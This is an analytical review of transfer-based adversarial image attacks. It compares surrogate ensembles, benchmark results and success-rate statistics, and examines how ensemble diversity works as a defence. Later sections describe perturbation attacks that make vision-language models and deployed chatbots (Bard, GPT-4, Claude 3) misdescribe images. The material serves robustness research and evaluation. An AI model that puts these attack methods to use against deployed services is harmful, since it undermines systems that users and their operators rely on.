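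The size of this gap depends on the attack, since Fan and colleagues' TPA nearly always fooled two transformers with a ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. Damage to the picture probably does not fully explain TPA's success, because the ordinary momentum attack did far worse on some networks with the same surrogate and budget. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) attributes the gap to structural differences. It improved transfer between architectures by adjusting the surrogate so that its features, including its responses to adversarial examples, match those of other models. Convolutional networks and transformers seem to share some weaknesses, but an ordinary attack on one kind of network often fails to exploit them.

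Targeted attacks also test whether models share weaknesses. If two models rely on the same fragile features, an attack that adds features of "cat" should make both classify the image as a cat. In the targeted tests by Liu's group and by Fan and colleagues, the second model usually did not choose the target class. At 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that most targeted attacks almost never transferred. Models therefore often misclassify the same picture in different ways. Targeted attacks transfer less often partly because an ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong classes and only one counts as success. Low targeted transfer rates are evidence against a single weakness common to all models, but they don't rule out partial overlap.

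### A relative among the surrogates

Chen and colleagues write that their attack succeeds at a very high rate as long as any surrogate resembles the target. Two of their targets are large XCiTs. The ensemble of six surrogates includes a smaller XCiT, XCiT-S12, while the ensemble of four standard ResNets has none. The table compares the two ensembles' success rates, in per cent, against three adversarially trained targets.

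| Target | Momentum, four ResNets | Momentum, six surrogates | Common Weakness Attack, four ResNets | Common Weakness Attack, six surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-M12 | 18.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 | 77.8 |
| XCiT-L12 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 18.2 | 71.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 38.6 | 42.5 | 38.2 | 79.1 |

The Common Weakness Attack fooled the larger XCiTs barely more often than ordinary momentum did when the surrogates included no related model. It fooled them more than three times as often when the surrogates included one. This fits poorly with the idea that the attack finds a weakness common to all models, since the four ResNets should then have been enough to reveal it.

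It is less clear whether similar training or similar design matters more, because the larger ensemble added two adversarially trained networks at once, XCiT-S12 and a ResNet-50. Success rose by 54 to 57 points on the two XCiTs, but it also rose by 41 points on Inception-ResNet-v2, which is not an XCiT. Similar training could therefore explain much of the gain, with similar design adding to it. Zheng and colleagues' ablation supports this reading, since removing their adversarially trained transformers lowered success only slightly while adversarially trained convolutional networks remained. Chen and colleagues could have separated the two causes by removing XCiT-S12 and keeping the ResNet-50.

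### Training models to fail differently

A defender who runs several models together wants them to share as few weaknesses as possible. Training methods such as DVERGE can reduce that overlap. In 2021, Yang and colleagues argued that each model needs a smooth loss, in addition to gradients that differ from those of the other models.

A Taylor expansion shows why. Let $g_2$ be the gradient of the second model's loss at a picture, and suppose that this loss has a curvature of at most κ in any direction. A change δ then alters the loss by at most

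$$|g_2 \cdot \delta| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

If the attacker moves along the first model's gradient and the two models' gradients are perpendicular, the first term is zero. The second term can still be large enough for the attack to transfer if the loss curves sharply. Yang and colleagues therefore trained ensembles for both perpendicular gradients and low curvature.

The guarantee is much easier to achieve for small changes. At a budget of 16/255, $\|\delta\|_2^2$ can reach 593, so keeping the second term below 1 requires a curvature κ below 0.0034. At 4/255, κ can be sixteen times as large.

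Later work supports the diagnosis more than it tests the remedy. Chen and colleagues cite Yang's group's finding that the variance of models' gradients does not always track how well attacks transfer. *Defense That Attacks* and Wang, Zheng and colleagues both find that making models robust one at a time, the usual method, leaves them with similar weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that switching at random between defences helps little if one attack works on all of them. They recommend making diversity of weaknesses a goal of defence, as Yang's group had tried to do, but they test no ensemble trained for diversity, so their experiments don't show whether one would withstand current attacks.

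Crawford and colleagues' results suggest why it is hard to keep the members of an ensemble from sharing weaknesses. Smoothing a network with SAM removed flaws that its copies mostly didn't share, but the shared features stayed as easy to alter as before. If fragile features help predict the label, ensemble members can avoid sharing them only by not using some of them, which may reduce accuracy.

### Vision-language models

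A vision-language model takes both pictures and text. In most recent designs, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, which a language model uses to produce an answer. Developers often reuse or imitate a few well-known encoders, so attacks might transfer between these models simply because their encoders are similar.

Other findings suggest that attacks may transfer poorly. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) finds that different encoders emphasise different regions of the same image, and that the regions an encoder emphasises differ from those that influence the full model's answer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) notes that some image-based attacks have failed to transfer between vision-language models.

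*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that match pictures with captions. Two are versions of CLIP, one with a transformer as its image encoder and one with a convolutional network. The other two, ALBEF and TCL, combine image and text more closely. Using the transformer CLIP as the surrogate, the researchers computed alterations on pictures with almost no content, either random noise or the average of a whole dataset, and then added them to real photographs. The alterations still fooled the surrogate and transferred fairly well to the other CLIP, but much less well to ALBEF and TCL. Part of an attack's alteration therefore depends little on the picture and reflects the surrogate's own responses. The researchers call this part *surrogate-specific bias*.

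Their attack tries to remove it. If $g_m$ is the gradient of the main attack and $g_r$ is the gradient obtained with the help of a nearly empty picture, they replace $g_m$ with

$$g_m - b\,\frac{\max(g_m \cdot g_r,\, 0)}{\|g_r\|_2^2}\; g_r ,$$

where b sets how much of the shared direction to subtract. The attack also changes one word of the caption. The table compares it with GLEAM, an earlier attack. It gives the percentage of pictures for which the model had ranked a correct caption first and no longer did so under attack.

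| Surrogate and target | GLEAM | With bias correction |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (transformer) to CLIP (convolutional) | 79.3 | 83.0 |
| CLIP (transformer) to ALBEF | 51.8 | 61.5 |
| CLIP (transformer) to TCL | 50.3 | 65.0 |
| ALBEF to TCL | 96.3 | 97.7 |
| TCL to ALBEF | 98.2 | 93.4 |

The corrected attack gained most between dissimilar models. It gained little between similar ones, and did worse than the uncorrected attack from TCL to ALBEF. This suggests that much of the "surrogate-specific" bias is shared within a model family and helps attacks on similar models. The table also partly separates the effects of training and encoder design. The attack transferred better to the convolutional CLIP, which shares the surrogate's training method, than to ALBEF, whose image encoder is a transformer like the surrogate's.

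In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested newer and much larger models. Their attacks alter a picture until several image encoders respond to it as they would to a chosen second picture. An attack succeeds if a language model judges an unseen model's descriptions of the two pictures to be close enough. The strongest existing attack they tested had an average success rate of 61.6% on six open models when it used three encoders and 72.6% when it used five. With five encoders, it averaged 48.8% on three proprietary frontier models. Chosen wrong content therefore transfers far better here than chosen labels did between image classifiers, though a roughly similar description is an easier goal than an exact label.

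One of the five surrogate encoders came from InternVL3, and one of the six open targets was InternVL3.5, a later model in the same series. When the number of encoders rose from three to five, success on InternVL3.5 increased by 13.8 points, compared with an average of 10.4 points on the other five open models. On two further sets of pictures, the increases were 13.5 against 10.2 points and 17.3 against 9.4. Including a related encoder seems to have added between three and eight points, but most of the improvement also occurred on models outside the series. This estimate is rough because the two sets of encoders differed in other ways as well. The other targets may also have encoders trained much as CLIP was, and Shahgir and colleagues did not test whether this similarity explains their results.

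The attack also depended heavily on the perturbation budget. When Shahgir and colleagues halved it to 8/255, the three-encoder version's success on the open models fell from 61.6% to 22.5%. In Crawford and colleagues' small classifiers, too, an attack needed a larger change to reach features that other copies also used.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues provide the most controlled evidence on encoder design. They kept the language model fixed and changed only the image encoder, comparing ordinary CLIP with three versions retrained to be robust. Attacks transferred among the robust encoders but only weakly from ordinary CLIP to the robust ones. Sharing a design was therefore not enough for attacks to transfer well when the training differed.

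## Judging a target that cannot be measured directly

In a strict transfer attack, the attacker does not know how the target was designed or trained, so they cannot deliberately choose related surrogates. They can see the loss on a surrogate after every step and adjust the attack if it stops falling, but they cannot see the loss on the target. Zheng and colleagues point out that two altered pictures can have similar losses on the surrogates and still transfer very differently, and the attacker cannot tell which will transfer better.

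Theory does not give the attacker a way to judge the target, because the discrepancy term in Zheng and colleagues' bound and the transferability error defined by Yao and colleagues both depend on target models that the attacker has never seen.

### Owners and outsiders

The target's owner has full access to its weights and can attack it without surrogates. In the benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, images built on ResNet-50 with the plain iterated attack fooled ViT, a standard vision transformer, only 7.5% of the time. Several attacks with full access to ViT fooled it on more than 99% of the same set of images. An outsider with only the first result would have had little idea how weak ViT was.

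In principle, the owner's test also covers every transfer attack within the budget, because the worst picture a full-access search could find is at least as harmful as any transferred one. In practice, the search can miss that picture, and some defences make a model's gradients uninformative without removing its errors. The owner therefore has reason to try pictures built on other models too.

A successful transfer proves that the target has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove that it has none, because a different alteration might work. OPS, an attack that averages over many random transformations of the picture, succeeded against ViT 90.6% of the time with the same surrogate, pictures and budget as the iterated attack. ViT was equally vulnerable in both tests, so the higher success rate came from a better search for alterations.

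More failures do not change this much. If 100 transferred pictures all fail, the success rate is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. But this limit applies only to that attack on similar pictures, not to a better attack.

### An average with no agreed weights

Chen and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a low average loss over the possible classifiers for a task, but they do not weight the average by saying how likely each classifier is to be the target. Zheng and colleagues refer to a distribution of target models but leave it unspecified because the attacker never observes it. Experimenters choose a list of targets and weight each one equally, so the list stands in for the distribution.

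Suppose an attack fools each of five convolutional networks 90% of the time and one transformer 30% of the time. The average over the six is 80%. If an attacker thinks that the unknown target is equally likely to be convolutional or a transformer, the forecast should be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 90\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 30\% = 60\%.$$

The measurements are the same in both cases. The 80% figure is based on the assumption that five targets in six are convolutional, but that proportion only reflects which targets the experimenter chose to test.

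The weights can also change which attack looks better. The 2026 benchmark includes LinBP and SGM, which both change how gradients flow back through the surrogate. Their overall averages are almost identical, at 46.6% and 46.5%. LinBP averages 72.1% to SGM's 64.9% on the three convolutional networks other than the surrogate, but SGM leads by 33.9% to 30.7% on the four transformers. An attacker would need to know which kind of target to expect before choosing between them.

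Even with agreed weights, an average is a poor predictor of an attack's success on a single target. In the benchmark, the momentum attack had an average success rate of 33.1% on the twelve models other than its surrogate, but its success on individual models ranged from 13.3% to 58.5%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. The uncertainty from testing 1,000 pictures is about 1.5 points. Testing more pictures would reduce that uncertainty but not the variation between models.

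### Substitutes for the target

The most common substitute for the target is a held-out model. It can reveal overfitting to the surrogates, but it is often closely related to them. An attacker who tested LinBP only on convolutional networks would expect a success rate of around 72%, more than twice its rate on transformers.

A stricter test leaves out a whole family of models, such as every transformer, and repeats this for each family in the collection. This gives a better forecast for a target from an unfamiliar family, but the forecast will be too low if the target belongs to the same family as one of the surrogates. An attacker with three families also gets only three results, which is little evidence for how a fourth would behave.

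Held-out tests also become less reliable the more they are used to choose between attacks. If an attacker tries twenty attacks and keeps the one that did best on the held-out models, its score there is probably too high, because the choice favours whichever attack happened to suit those models. Choosing the attack on one group of models and reporting its success on another avoids this bias.

Levy and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the attacker rank finished examples by how likely they are to transfer. In its simplest form, the score of an altered picture $x$ is the share of $m$ held-out models $h_1, \dots, h_m$ that it fools:

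$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[h_j(x) \ne y\big].$$

An attack might fool the target on 200 of 1,000 altered pictures, while 100 of the 1,000 fool every held-out model. If 80 of those 100 also fool the target, an attacker who submits one of them succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 20% for a picture chosen at random from the 1,000. A defender who looked only at the average success rate would badly underestimate this attacker.

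Held-out models can be useful for ranking pictures even if their success rates are far too high to forecast the target's, as long as the pictures that fool more of them are also more likely to fool the target. But if the target's weaknesses differ from theirs, the top-ranked pictures may be no more likely to fool it than the rest.

The attacker can choose among surrogates instead of among pictures. In 2023, Maho and colleagues described a method that sends the target a few queries, compares its answers with those of several candidate surrogates, and selects the most similar surrogate. Fan and colleagues give a theoretical argument for choosing by similarity. They conclude that a surrogate only has to make predictions similar to the target's on natural pictures, even if its design and training data are different.

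That conclusion is too strong, because recent classifiers make similar predictions on natural images whether or not they share weaknesses. Fan and colleagues' bound also depends on the difference between the two models' gradients, which cannot be determined from their predictions. Hwang and colleagues' transfer-based similarity measure is more relevant, but it requires attacking the target.

An attacker who can send a few queries could also submit finished adversarial examples and count the successes. If 3 out of 10 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If 30 out of 100 succeed, the interval narrows to about 21% to 40%. Ten queries can therefore show that a target is vulnerable, but not how vulnerable it is. Both this test and Maho's method break the strict rule if the attacker uses the answers to choose the next attack.

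### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues aimed to compare attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 images from a standard set that matches ImageNet's labels, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps of 1.6/255. The surrogate was ResNet-50 unless an attack needed something else. The test models were four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defended systems. One defended system was an adversarially trained network, three cleaned the image before classifying it, and the fifth, randomised smoothing, took a vote over noisy copies.

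The benchmark sorts attacks into six kinds. The table lists the untargeted attack with the highest overall average in each kind. Success rates are in per cent, and the second column of numbers excludes the surrogates.

| Kind of attack | Best attack | Average of all 13 models | Average without surrogates | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of gradients | MEF | 77.5 | 75.7 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
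| Transformed input pictures | OPS | 91.2 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 60.9 |
| Different loss function | BFA | 71.6 | 68.9 | 52.7 | 44.6 |
| A trained generator of alterations | LTP | 75.1 | 73.0 | 53.5 | 41.1 |
| Modified surrogate | DRA | 86.4 | 85.8 | 75.3 | 70.8 |
| Ensemble | MBA | 74.1 | 63.0 | 53.7 | 48.6 |

DRA retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of natural images more closely. DRA was the most successful attack against the adversarially trained network, although OPS did better overall. Wang and colleagues warn against reading such a table as a ranking of ideas, because an attacker can combine attacks of different kinds. The benchmark also does not equalise computation, which differs greatly between attacks.

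Comparisons between attacks of the same kind are more reliable, and some reflect poorly on the field. Variance tuning, from 2021, averaged 52.7%. Several later gradient attacks did worse, including one from 2024 that averaged 39.9%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers leave out strong earlier attacks and then report an improvement.

Targeted attacks transferred much less well, even with 300 steps. The best average was 56.6%, from L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks and learns which image transformations to apply as it runs. Everywhere, the best transformation attack designed for targeted use, averaged 41.3%, although the benchmark's text describes it as the state of the art.

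### Where the Common Weakness Attack stands

For ensemble attacks, the benchmark lists four convolutional surrogates: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3. None of them is adversarially trained. The table shows average success rates as percentages.

| Attack | All 13 models | Nine models outside the ensemble | Four transformers | Five defended systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA | 74.1 | 63.0 | 71.0 | 56.6 |
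| AdaEA | 67.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 51.5 |
| Plain averaging | 66.8 | 52.2 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| SVRE | 66.2 | 51.4 | 54.2 | 49.2 |
| SMER | 65.3 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 48.7 |
| Common Weakness Attack | 59.7 | 43.2 | 39.7 | 46.0 |
| LGV | 58.8 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Ghost Networks | 43.9 | 30.1 | 24.7 | 34.5 |

The Common Weakness Attack did nine points worse than plain averaging on the models outside the ensemble, and almost fifteen points worse on the transformers. It also fooled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, only 87.1% of the time, compared with 99.4% for plain averaging. So it failed to find a weakness common to even the four models it could inspect for about one picture in eight.

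Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that methods which adjust the surrogates' weights or regularise their gradients outperform plain ensembles, citing AdaEA, SVRE, SMER and the Common Weakness Attack. Their table does not support this, because only AdaEA has a higher average than plain averaging, and its lead is 0.3 points, or three pictures in a thousand.

The result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' weaker results on standard transformers when they used four standard ResNets as surrogates. The benchmark's ensemble is similar to that less favourable setup. The benchmark's results limit how far the original success rates generalise but don't contradict them.

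MBA's lead is harder to interpret. MBA trains a network a little further and then samples many versions of its weights from an approximate probability distribution. According to the benchmark's caption, every attack used all four surrogates, but Ghost Networks, which also makes variants of a network, fooled Inception v3 only 51.6% of the time. That is implausibly low for a surrogate the attack had full access to, so some of these attacks may have used ResNet-50 alone. If MBA was one of them, it used many versions of one design to beat attacks that used four different designs.

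### What a success rate counts

The benchmark's overall averages include the surrogates, which almost any iterated attack can fool. The plain iterated attack's printed average is 27.7%, but it falls to 21.7% without ResNet-50, on which the attack scored 99.6%.

Including the surrogate in the average can reverse a ranking. I-FGS²M, a variant of the iterated attack, has a higher printed average than the one-step attack, 31.4% against 30.3%, but the one-step attack leads on the other twelve models, 28.7% to 25.7%. The one-step attack is weak on the surrogate, so including that model raises its average only a little. In the ensemble table, LGV moves above the Common Weakness Attack when the four surrogates are excluded.

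The distortion is greatest for targeted ensemble attacks. Plain averaging scored about 99% on three of the four convolutional networks and 40.4% on the fourth, but averaged 0.3% on the transformers and defended systems. Its printed average of 26.2% makes this look like moderate transfer.

The benchmark also counts towards an attack's score every picture that the model mislabels afterwards, including those it would have mislabelled anyway. This matters little for a very accurate model but a great deal for the adversarially trained network, on which the basic attacks all score about 40% and no untargeted attack scores below 38.4%.

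The benchmark does not give this network's *clean error*, the share of unaltered pictures it mislabels. The adversarially trained networks in *Defense That Attacks* mislabelled between 31 and 50%, so a clean error near 40% would be unremarkable. Let $e$ be the clean error, $s$ the printed success rate and $t$ the success rate on pictures that the model had labelled correctly. If the attack never corrects an existing mistake, then

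$$s = e + (1-e)\,t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{s-e}{1-e}.$$

The table shows what the printed rates would mean if the clean error were 38%.

| Attack | Printed success rate (%) | Success on correctly labelled pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated | 39.7 | 2.7 |
| Momentum | 40.6 | 4.2 |
| Variance tuning | 41.9 | 6.3 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 15.5 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 36.9 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 52.9 |

MEF scores about a sixth higher than momentum on the printed figures, but nearly four times as high on the corrected ones. The correction thus makes the network look much more robust to basic attacks and makes the differences between attacks much larger. Randomised smoothing shows a similar floor, with most basic attacks scoring between 26 and 28%. Anyone with the two models could settle the matter by running the 1,000 unaltered pictures through them.

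### One attack, two success rates

Two careful studies can report very different numbers for what looks like the same test. Fan and colleagues built examples on ResNet-50 with the momentum attack and fooled a ViT 43.1% of the time. In the benchmark, the figure is 14.5%, although both studies used a budget of 16/255 and steps of 1.6/255.

Fan and colleagues used 20 steps, while the benchmark used 10. When Fan and colleagues compared 10 steps with 20 for three other attacks, the success rates changed by less than one point, so the number of steps is an unlikely explanation. It cannot be ruled out, because they ran that comparison only on convolutional networks, where success was already high.

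The pictures differ too. Fan and colleagues drew theirs at random, so their rate probably includes pictures their ViT already mislabelled before the attack. This alone would raise 14.5% to 43.1% only if the ViT mislabelled a third of unaltered pictures, which is high for a standard ViT. If it mislabelled 20%, the expected rate would be 31.6%.

Other attacks are a further check, because a high clean error should raise all their success rates. The table compares the two studies' success rates (in per cent) against ViT, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

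| Attack | Fan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 43.1 | 14.5 |
| Random resizing | 40.3 | 27.5 |
| Variance tuning | 54.8 | 31.9 |
| SSA (changes frequencies) | 54.2 | 50.7 |
| RAP | 62.6 | 23.8 |
| Block shuffling | 82.3 | 54.3 |

The gap between the two studies is 39 points for RAP but less than four for SSA. If the attacks were otherwise equally strong in both studies, the SSA figures would imply a clean error of at most about 7%. No single difference in the pictures can therefore explain the whole table. The ranking also changes, since RAP beats SSA in one study and does less than half as well in the other.

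Some of this must come from how each group ran the attacks. The benchmark adds random resizing to the momentum attack, which nearly doubles its success. In Fan and colleagues' study, random resizing does slightly worse than momentum, which suggests that they used it without momentum. They say they took each attack's settings from its original paper.

The networks themselves may also differ. Fan and colleagues do not say which of the several sizes of ViT they used, or which version of ResNet-50's weights served as the surrogate. Wang and colleagues note that the torchvision library has released newer ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation, that are more robust, and they recommend that researchers use them. Two surrogates with the same name but different weights give the attacker different gradients.

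The momentum attack also had higher rates in Fan's study than in the benchmark on other targets. The rates were 68.6% and 37.4% on Inception v3, 55.9% and 28.1% on Swin (another transformer), and 66.5% and 53.4% on MobileNet-v2. An unusual ViT therefore cannot be the main cause. A difference in the surrogate's weights is a good candidate because it would affect every target, but only a rerun with one setting changed at a time could confirm it.

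Wang and colleagues note another difference between studies that papers often omit. Some researchers test adversarial examples as arrays of decimal numbers, but an attacker would usually have to save them as image files, which rounds each colour value to a whole number or compresses the picture. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the examples as image files before testing them. An example that fails after saving would be of little use against a deployed service.

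### Small tests on deployed services

Tests on commercial services avoid the need to choose a research model as the target, but they are usually small. In 2023, Chen and colleagues attacked Bard, a Google chatbot that could describe pictures. On 100 pictures, their method succeeded 28% of the time and the baseline 20%, a difference they describe as a large margin.

If the two sets of results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

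$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28\times 0.72}{100}+\frac{0.20\times 0.80}{100}} \approx 0.060.$$

The 8-point difference is about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good attacks would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time, so the test is weak evidence that the new method was better. It is much stronger evidence that Bard was vulnerable, because some genuine successes are enough to show that.

If both attacks used the same 100 pictures, a paired test would be more appropriate. It counts only the pictures on which one attack succeeded and the other failed. If the new method fooled Bard on all 20 of the baseline's pictures and on 8 more, the evidence for it would be strong, because chance would produce such a one-sided split less than 1% of the time. If the two attacks succeeded on entirely different pictures, the split would be 28 to 20, which chance could easily produce. The difference would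 be significant at the usual 5% level only if there were 12 or fewer pictures on which only one attack succeeded. We cannot tell from the two percentages alone which case applies, and Google has since replaced Bard, so nobody can repeat the test on the same system.

Success is also hard to judge when the target writes a description instead of choosing a label. Fan and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude 3, and a volunteer rated the descriptions from 1 (totally wrong) to 5 (precise). The success rates depend heavily on which ratings count as successes. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for the published choice (ratings of 1 and 2) and two alternatives.

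| Ratings counted as successes | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 26 | 32 |
| 1 and 2 | 56 | 62 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 83 | 88 |

The scale makes the cut-off hard to defend. A score of 2 covers minor errors, while a 3 means the system did not correctly recognise the main object. An attack could therefore count as failed when the answer missed the main object, and as successful when the answer had only a minor error. The difference between the two chatbots is also less than one standard error if the samples are independent, so the test does not show that either was more robust.

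The same study found that many of the pictures that failed to fool Google's image services contained people. ImageNet has no label for "person", so an attack built on an ImageNet classifier was not optimised to disturb the features that identify one. Testing on a held-out ImageNet classifier would not have revealed this, because it lacks the same label.
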